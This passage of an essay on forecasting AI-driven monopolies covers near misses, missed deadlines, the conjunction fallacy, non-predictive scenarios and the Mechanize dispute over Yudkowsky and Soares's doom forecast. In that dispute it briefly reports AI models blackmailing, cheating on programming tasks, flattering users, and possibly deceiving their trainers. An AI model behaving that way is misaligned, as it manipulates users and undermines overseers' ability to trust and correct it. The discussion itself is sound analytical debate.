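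A second defence is that monopoly nearly happened. This deserves some weight if both sides gave near misses a probability beforehand. Suppose the claimant gave 0.8 to monopoly, 0.15 to the largest chain falling short with a peak share of at least 60 per cent, and 0.05 to any lower peak. A sceptic gave the same three results 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the chain falls short after reaching 66 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 0.15 to 0.1, which slightly favours the claimant. If it never passes 45 per cent, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.7, or 1 to 14. The forecast of monopoly scores badly either way, but a near miss can support the theory behind it. Tetlock's second study suggests that, without numbers given in advance, the claimant might call 45 per cent a near miss too.

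The claimant might instead say that monopoly is only late. That is reasonable if the original forecast allowed for delay, though it usually has a cost. Suppose the claimant gave monopoly a probability of 0.8 by 2040 and 0.9 by 2045. Once 2040 has passed without one, the probability that it comes by 2045 should be

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

A claimant who still says 0.8 has abandoned the earlier numbers. The 0.5 is also generous, because it leaves out any doubt that the missed deadline casts on the theory.

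Finally, the claimant might blame an outside shock. If a war cut off the supply of AI chips and chains had to shut down their central systems, it would be unfair to treat the result as an ordinary failure of the forecast. But an event counts as an outside shock only if the theory did not cover it. A competition authority's response to a large, growing company is part of the process that leads to monopoly or prevents it, so the claimant should have forecast it.

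Shocks are also common. If the chance of a war, pandemic or financial crisis large enough to be blamed for a failed forecast is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The claimant should therefore list beforehand the shocks that would excuse a failed forecast and say how each would prevent a monopoly. A sceptic must be able to use the same list if a monopoly does form, for example because a pandemic bankrupted every small chain.

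### Why detailed stories are convincing

A forecaster can make monopoly seem more likely by telling a detailed story about it. In one such story, a chain's AI cuts its costs, the chain starts a price war, its rivals run out of money, and the chain buys them all by 2040. Each step explains the next, but the whole story cannot be more probable than the simple claim that one chain will dominate by 2040, because that claim is true whenever the story is.

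Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied mistakes of this kind in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known experiment describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

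One objection is that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment avoided this problem by showing each person only one description. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

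A story can still give someone a good reason to change a forecast. An analyst who had forgotten about Poland might reasonably raise the estimate for a suspension of relations after reading about an invasion. The mistake is to rate a suspension for any reason as less probable than an invasion and a suspension together.

The rule also allows a high conditional probability. In the earlier example, monopoly had a probability of 0.8 given the conditions but only 0.31 overall. A vivid account of central AI systems can make readers forget that difference. Once they have imagined the systems in place, they may judge the ending as if the systems were certain to exist.

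Asking for counts instead of percentages can help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. A forecaster could imagine 100 possible versions of 2040, count those in which one grocery chain dominates, and then count how many of those chains became dominant through a price war.

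### Scenarios that make no prediction

A scenario can be useful even if nobody claims it is probable. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios to help policymakers prepare for different futures. It considered assigning probabilities but decided not to, and describes the scenarios as "not predictive".

CFG began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible. Each factor either happens or does not. One of them, a "clear front-runner", means a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is the public release of a powerful model, which CFG expects to limit how far any developer can pull ahead.

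Nine yes-or-no factors can combine in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and then revised these with the help of 20 experts. In one of the final scenarios, "Silicon Blackmail", AI development becomes concentrated in a few private companies.

This method exposes assumptions that can go unstated in a single story. CFG rejected combinations in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race before AI can greatly accelerate AI research. A reader who thinks governments might race much earlier can see where to disagree. The method also makes errors easier to find. CFG's table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation for rejecting a combination describes the same factor as a lead of at least one year.

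The number of scenarios with a dominant company doesn't indicate how likely a dominant company is, because which scenarios to include is an editorial choice. CFG left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because they were less relevant to policy, and says this was "not because it is unlikely". If three of ten scenarios had a dominant company, it would be a mistake to conclude that the probability of one is 0.3.

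A scenario becomes a prophecy if its readers later present it as a successful prediction. A varied enough set of scenarios will almost always include one that resembles what happened. CFG would have to add a date, a way of measuring the lead and a probability to turn "clear front-runner" into a forecast that could be wrong.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In November 2025, Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's AI forecast as untestable. They say they don't expect the two to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory of how AI training works should also make predictions about existing systems.

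Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists misbehaviour such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks and excessive flattery by ChatGPT. They say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit a theory of human drives better. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology because it reasons at length about ideal beings that do not exist, often through parables.

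The best reply to the argument from AI's good behaviour comes from S.K., who argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If the theory that AI will cause catastrophe and the theory that it won't both predict that weak systems won't try, the absence of attempts favours neither. This weakens the argument from good behaviour, but it isn't evidence for catastrophe.

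Another reply defends arguments that don't rest on experiments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that since a person can devise a strategy for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might find one too. This shows that deception is possible, but the confidence in the book's title needs a further argument that deception is very likely.

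*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a post on the same forum, accepts that the pessimists' theory is hard to test and calls for AI safety researchers to make claims that others can check. But it disagrees that pessimists look suspicious for reaching the same conclusion by many different arguments. It notes that a decade ago, many researchers expected human-level AI soon but disagreed about which method would produce it, and that optimists also disagree about why AI will be safe.

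### What carries over to monopoly

The demand for earlier predictions applies even more strongly to theories of monopoly. Such a theory should predict what will happen to costs, market shares and new competitors before the monopoly is complete, and researchers can measure all three. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft to show that power comes in degrees, since Microsoft is hard to control but cannot take over the world. Market power also comes in degrees, so someone who predicts a monopoly has less reason to claim that nothing will be visible until it is complete.

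S.K.'s reply applies only in part. If central AI systems do not yet run whole industries, the absence of the monopolies they are supposed to cause is weak evidence against the forecast. But whereas believers in catastrophe expect to get only one chance, industries can adopt central systems one at a time, and researchers could still study freight after a monopoly formed in insurance.

A forecast of monopoly can reasonably rest on several arguments, but confidence in it should fall if one of them fails. If cost savings, user data and faster AI research each had an independent 0.3 probability of producing a monopoly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If experiments then showed that user data gave the leader no advantage, the chance should fall to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. A forecaster who stayed at 66 per cent would have to explain what the argument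 about data had added to the original estimate.

Bets on a grocery monopoly are also easier to arrange. Both sides would still be alive and money would still be useful, so the loser could pay once the outcome was known. By contrast, two commenters under the essay discussed a bet in which the optimist would pay $1,000 immediately and the pessimist would repay $2,000, adjusted for stock-market returns, at the end of 2034 if the optimist won. The pessimist needed the money first because it would be worthless after a catastrophe or in a world of unlimited abundance. The discussion stopped before they settled the terms.

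The dispute over whether AI has human or alien drives does not apply to forecasts of AI monopoly, and neither does the essay's comparison of AI training with evolution. Even a perfectly obedient AI could give its owner lower costs than every competitor.

### A checklist for three arguments

Five questions are enough to find most of the gaps in a forecast of consolidation or in an argument against such a forecast. The table applies them to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter on central control, Gietelink Oldenziel's LessWrong post on mergers between AI companies, and Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly.

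| Question | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Gietelink Oldenziel | Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others measure the condition without looking at the outcome? | Partly: company records show who decides, but the gain from coordination is hard to measure | Partly: others can count chips, but not whether chips matter "more than anything else" | Yes: they can measure the delay and cost of matching the leading model |
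| Are there a threshold and a deadline? | No: only directions of change | A deadline, but no definition of a "major" company | No: they don't say how long fast following must last |
| Is there a probability? | No | No: only words such as "might" and "inevitable" | No |
| What would count against it early? | Firms with better systems giving local managers more discretion | New developers reaching the frontier without joining a larger company | Followers taking longer and spending more to catch up |
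| Are the exceptions limited? | They name turbulent periods, laws and rare cases, but set no time limits | No | They name physical work, where user data might matter more, but give no date |

None of the three is a prophecy in Popper's sense, because other people can examine the reasons behind each. Gietelink Oldenziel comes closest when he asks whether mergers are inevitable, but his post is the easiest of the three to prove wrong because it sets a deadline. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a much better theory, but they could explain away many years without centralisation as a turbulent transition.

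Goldstein and Salib could use the same defences as the people they criticise. Suppose that in 2030 competitors need 18 months to match the leading model. A defender of fast following could say that one follower nearly caught up, that the others are only late, or that a chip shortage delayed them. The past trend of lags of about six months depends on followers being able to hire researchers, obtain chips and learn from published methods.

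A testable version would apply only if the largest follower has at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The prediction would be that two independent companies will each match every leading model released in 2029 on an agreed set of paid tasks, within nine months and for no more than half of what the leader spent. Goldstein and Salib could give this a probability of 0.8, and someone who expects monopoly could give it 0.3. If the followers had the computing power and still took 18 months, Goldstein and Salib would receive a Brier score of 0.64 and their opponent would receive 0.09, where lower is better.
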